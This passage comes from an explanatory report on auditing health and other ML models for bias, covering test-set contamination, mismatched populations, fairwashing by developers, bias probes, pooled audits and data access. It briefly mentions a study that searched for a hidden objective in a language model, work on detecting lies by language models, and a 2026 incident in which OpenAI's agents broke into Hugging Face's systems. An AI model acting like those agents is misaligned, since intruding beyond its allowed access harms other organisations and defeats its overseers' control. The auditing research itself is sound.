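A random sample contains few people with unusual combinations of traits. If a combination occurs in one patient in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 patients will include about three with that combination and has a 5% chance of including none. Even if the model gets all three right, its error rate for these patients could be as high as 63%, because a model with that error rate has a 5% chance of being right three times in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

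Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take 59 such patients without an error, and it would take about 59,000 random tests to include that many. Looking for them directly is quicker, but the tester has to know which combination of traits to look for. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations, and testing 59 people with each would take about 60,000 cases.

A hospital can use a description of the training data to focus its tests on groups with few or no examples in the data. Without that description, it has to rely on its clinicians to guess where the model might fail.

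### Test cases that were in the training data

Overlap between test and training data can completely hide a gap in accuracy between two groups. For example, a model might correctly answer 85% of new questions about group A but only 75% about group B. If a test has 1,000 questions about each group, and 400 of the group B questions were in the training data, the model may get all 400 right, along with 450 of the other 600. It would then score 850 out of 1,000 for both groups.

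Overlap can easily be uneven in this way. If only one public dataset covers a small group, the developer and the tester may both have used it.

Researchers have tried to detect overlap in language models without seeing the training data. A membership inference test estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, often by measuring whether the text is unusually predictable to the model. Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared leading black-box tests. All had an AUC of about 0.5 across several models, no better than guessing. According to *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), membership is inherently hard to infer because developers train these models on enormous collections and usually use each text only once.

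Tests of a whole dataset can do better because they add up many weak signals. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes methods that compare the suspect test set with a reference set the model has not seen. The two sets must otherwise be alike. If the reference questions are newer or harder, the model will do worse on them even if it never saw either set. The paper counts such mismatches among the main ways detection fails.

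A test based on the order of the questions does not need a reference set. Public datasets have a published order, and a model that never saw the file should be no more likely to favor that order than any other. The tester can measure the probability the model assigns to the questions in the published order and in 99 random ones. If the model never saw the file, the published order has a 1% chance of ranking first. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that such tests have provable control over false alarms. But they require the model's probabilities, which a supplier may not provide, and they can miss a model that learned the same questions in a different order.

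Some models can reproduce a test's questions when given only its name, which is strong evidence that the questions were in the training data. A model that fails to reproduce them may still have learned from them.

A supplier's assurance that it removed test questions from the training data is also incomplete. Developers commonly search for matching runs of words, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that rephrased questions often escape this kind of filter. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that small changes in wording can also alter the results of outside detection methods, and that the problem is hardest for models whose developers do not disclose the data.

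The most dependable test uses cases that the developer cannot have had. These might be patient records created after the training data's cutoff date, or questions that staff write and never publish. In the example, a test with 250 new questions about each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For image classifiers and risk scores, a hospital should also check whether it ever shared records with the developer, perhaps through a research project.

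### Why outputs rarely reveal the cause

Suppose a model misses 20% of ill patients in group A and 40% in group B. At least three different faults in the training data could produce exactly these figures:

| Fault | What the training data would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | 4,000 ill patients from group A and 60 from group B | Add ill patients from group B |
| Flawed label | Many ill patients in group B recorded as healthy because nobody tested them | Find a better label or correct the old one |
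| Shortcut | Most scans showing disease came from a hospital that few group B patients attend | Balance the hospitals or remove the trace that identifies them |

Further output tests can narrow the possibilities. A shortcut becomes more likely if the model works equally well for both groups among patients scanned at the hospital that supplied most of the training scans that showed disease. But to run this test, the tester needs to know which hospital that was. Similarly, nobody could confirm why the care-management algorithm was biased without knowing what it was trained to predict.

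Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams tried to find a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, and a team that could only query the model did not. This suggests that deeper access helps explain behaviour, but the successful team had both weights and data, so the result does not show which mattered.

### How the choice of inputs changes the result

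An outside auditor often has to invent test cases or borrow them from another population. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) prove in *P2NIA* that the resulting error can be as large as the mismatch between the auditor's population and the real one. To measure the mismatch, they compare each category of people's share of the two populations and take the largest difference.

The proof uses a model that treats most people fairly and a few very unfairly. For instance, a system might approve half the online applicants from each group, but all postal applicants from group A and none from group B. If everyone applies online, the true gap in approval rates is zero, but an auditor whose test cases include 10% postal applicants will measure rates of 55% and 45%, a gap of 10 points. Conversely, an auditor who tests only online applicants will miss a real gap among postal ones.

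This is an extreme case, so the researchers also tried real census data. They trained a model on Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The true gap between men and women in its predictions was 0.01, or one percentage point. When they estimated the gap using people from other states, the average error was 0.13. With data from six of those states, the auditor would have wrongly concluded that the gap exceeded a limit of 0.2.

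The result matters most to regulators, journalists and researchers who have no records from the place where a system operates. A hospital that tests a model on its own patients already measures the gap in the right population, so it does not need the gap for the people in the developer's data.

### When a developer answers auditors differently

A developer who can recognise an auditor's queries could answer them differently from ordinary ones. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, point out that this risk arises whenever the audited company also controls the interface that auditors use. An auditor who relies on that interface alone cannot detect the practice. The researchers propose comparing the interface's answers with an independent source of the system's ordinary decisions. The two sources need not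 match perfectly, as long as the auditor can estimate how far they would differ if the developer were honest.

Auditors can also check answers against what they already know about the task. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, analyse an auditor who holds cases with known correct answers and becomes suspicious if the system gets too many wrong. They prove that this knowledge offers no protection if the developer has it too, so the auditor should use private cases rather than a public dataset. The proof assumes that an honest system would pass the auditor's check and that a fair system could too. In their experiments, a developer could hide almost no unfairness on an easy task from an auditor with a large set of private cases. On harder tasks, where honest models also make many mistakes, some unfairness could stay hidden even from an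 auditor with thousands of cases.

Auditors can detect substituted answers more easily when they see more than the final decision. In a simulation by Goyal and colleagues, an auditor who saw only the decisions of small classifiers could not tell honest answers from substituted ones, no matter how many queries the auditor made. Access to the raw scores raised the AUC from 0.5 by an average of 0.08, and access to the internal layers raised it by about another 0.11.

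Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* mentions two research collaborations with Meta. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in the data they had received, and in the other, critics found that an algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. Neither discrepancy proves an intention to deceive.

A deployer is in a better position than an outside auditor because it can compare test answers with those its staff received in ordinary use. If the deployer runs the model on its own computers, the supplier may not see the queries.

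### Queries that return only comparisons

Developers worry that an auditor who collects enough of a model's answers could reconstruct it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes queries that return less information. The auditor submits one person from each group, such as a man and a woman applying for a loan. The developer returns only the difference between the two decisions, which is +1 if the system approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it approves both or neither. If the system approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the average difference is 0.1 regardless of how the auditor pairs them.

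The number of queries needed depends on how many different patterns of answers the possible models could give. Ajarra and Basu measure this with a "multi-star number", the largest number of pairs for which two candidate models could differ on one pair and agree on everything else, so that no other query would reveal the difference. When this number is finite, the number of queries needed for a very accurate audit grows only logarithmically with the accuracy demanded. They prove that in at least one problem the multi-star number is finite even though the corresponding number for reconstructing the model is infinite.

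They also prove that finding a small set of comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives developers only limited protection. An answer of +1 reveals that the system approved the man and refused the woman, so only an answer of 0 conceals the individual decisions. A problem that is hard in general can also be easy for a particular model.

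On COMPAS data and two other public datasets, the method generally estimated the gap more accurately after 1,000 queries than direct sampling or reconstruction, although reconstruction was almost exact when it found the right model. For a version designed for dishonest developers, the error on COMPAS rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 when the developer could tamper with 40% of the answers. That version assumes that the developer falsifies fewer than half the answers and that similar pairs usually have the same honest answer.

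Bias probes measure only differences in how often a system approves or flags people, not whether a medical model misses more disease in one group.

### Pooling results from several auditors

Auditors with few cases can combine their results without sharing records. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, simulated 20 auditors who tested how often a language model labelled comments about different religious groups as toxic. On a scale from −1 to 1, the middle 90% of their estimates of the gap between groups spanned 0.14 when the auditors had similar comments and 1.81 when their comments differed greatly. In the second case, many auditors got the direction of the gap wrong.

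The researchers recommend adding up the auditors' counts instead of averaging their gaps. The two methods can give very different answers:

| | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | None |
| Auditor 2 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | None |
| Combined counts | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 370 of 1,000 (37%) | 24 points |

The combined counts give the correct gap for all 2,000 people, but the whole gap arises because most of group B lives where the system flags more people of both groups. Similarly, the racial gaps in AUC for the chest X-ray models disappeared within each hospital. Auditors should therefore publish both the combined and the separate figures.

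Pooling creates a new risk that a participant will send false counts. The method proposed by Biswas and colleagues has auditors report in rounds and gives less weight to anyone whose new counts do not fit their earlier ones. It does not compare auditors with one another, because an honest clinic with unusual patients would then look suspicious. In tests with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, an unfair model passed as fair in 97% of audits without this protection and in 3% with it. A model only just outside the limit still passed 9% of the time. The method assumes that the honest auditors' cases together represent the population, that the dishonest auditors do not coordinate, and that the developer answers audit queries normally.

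### Ways to examine data without disclosing them

An auditor can inspect the records on the developer's premises and take away only totals. How much this reveals depends on the terms of access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. The investigation concerned security, but a bias auditor could face the same restrictions. Before starting, the auditor should secure the right to choose which groups to compare, run new queries and publish error rates.

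The developer can instead release artificial or altered records. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor name the groups of interest and the number of records. The developer runs its model on real people's data and then either adds random noise to the records or generates synthetic ones with the same relationships between group, true outcome and decision. The auditor calculates the gap from the released records without querying the model.

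The auditor can still estimate how often the system flags a group when the records contain random noise, because the auditor knows how much noise there is. Suppose the developer keeps 73% of the yes-or-no decisions and reverses the rest at random. If the system really flagged 30% of a group, about 41% of the released records will be marked "flagged" (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27). The auditor can calculate the original 30% from the 41%, but nobody can be sure about any one person's decision.

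Stronger privacy makes the estimate less accurate. The standard measure of privacy, ε, limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any released result. The limit is a factor of about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10, the setting used for most of the *P2NIA* results. The comparison also favored the scheme, because the auditor it was compared with invented test cases by choosing each characteristic at random, which few real auditors would do.

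Synthetic data may also misrepresent a subgroup, such as women over 75, that nobody named before the developer generated the data. This scheme relies on the developer to generate the data honestly.

A trusted third party can help with both honesty and overlap. It could receive coded patient identifiers from the developer and the hospital, count the matches in each group, and return only those totals. The totals would show how many patients overlap, which outside tests of the model measure poorly, but they would miss a patient who appears under different identifiers. It is difficult to find a third party that both sides trust. Biswas and colleagues avoid a central body because organisations in different countries may not agree on one, and a compromised one could dictate the result.

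### Do the training data matter if the outputs pass?

In *Training Data Tell Us a Lot*, Paprica (2025) argues that policymakers, clinicians and patients should examine training data to see whom a health tool is likely to serve. She starts from the principle that the data, task and method must fit together. If a tool is supposed to work for everyone but its data on some groups are incomplete or wrong, there may be no method that can compensate. Her example is dermatology, where most image datasets do not describe patients' ethnicity or skin tone and researchers have found that models do worse on dark skin.

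Her practical argument is stronger. Researchers have developed far more predictive models than anyone has tested outside the place where they were built. Comparing a model's training data with a hospital's own patients is an easy way to decide which models to test fully, and for which groups.

Paprica also cites thresholds from a technical guide by Accessibility Standards Canada. If people with a relevant characteristic make up more than 50% of the training data, the guide allows use with standard precautions. Between 20% and 50%, a person has to monitor the tool's decisions, and below 20% nobody should use it. Paprica accepts that the right numbers depend on context. Taken literally, the 20% threshold would prohibit using many tools for people over 80 and for most ethnic minorities, including tools that tests have shown to work well for them. A percentage is also a poor guide to how much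 a model could learn, since 1% of ten million records is 100,000, whereas 30% of 200 records is only 60.

The opposing view is that people are affected by what a system does, not by how it learned to do it. Racially balanced pretraining data did not narrow the gaps between groups in the chest X-ray encoders, which supports this view. In simulations by Goyal and colleagues, auditors measured gaps well from outputs alone. The researchers suggest that auditors who cannot get one resource, such as access to a model's internals, could negotiate for more of another, such as queries. But how well this trade works depends on the question. When the researchers tried to detect lies by language models, 3,000 transcripts without access to the internals gave slightly worse results on average than 100 transcripts with it.

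Paprica does not claim that examining the data is enough. She notes that labels can mislead even when every group is well represented, that developers can sometimes compensate for small groups, and that many harms have nothing to do with training data. The two sides disagree mainly about how good output tests are in practice. A test is better evidence than any description of the data when the group is large, the cases are new, and the diagnoses are reliable. But a good result may mean very little for a rare combination of traits, or when the only available diagnoses have the same flaw as the training labels.

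Developers also object that their data are trade secrets and that patients' records are private. These objections apply much more to the records than to group counts. Offering query access to the model instead does not remove the risk. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which researchers used such access alone to infer features of a model, extract some of its training data or train a copy. As a reasonable compromise, developers could disclose group counts and the definition of the label to every buyer, and let an auditor bound by confidentiality see the records when a test finds a serious gap that nobody can explain.

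### What each level of access can establish

| Question | Outputs only | Outputs and a description of the data | The data themselves as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a gap between groups? | Yes, if the cases are representative, new to the model and correctly labelled | The same, with a better idea of which groups to test | The same |
| Does the system fail people with rare combinations of traits? | Only if the tester thinks of the combination and finds enough cases | The description shows where to look first | Exact counts show where examples are missing, but a test is still necessary |
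| Were test cases in the training data? | Outside tests are unreliable, so new cases are safer | Sources and dates show where overlap is likely | A search finds exact copies and some altered ones |
| Does the label measure the right thing? | The tester can compare scores with an independent measure but cannot be sure what the label was | The tester knows the label and can look for people it misses | The tester can compare the label with an independent measure in each group |
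| What caused a gap? | Several explanations usually remain | Some explanations become much less likely | Audits and retraining can often identify the cause |
| Does the developer answer auditors as it answers everyone else? | Only a second source of ordinary answers can show this | The description does not help | The data do not settle it, but running one's own copy of the system avoids the problem |
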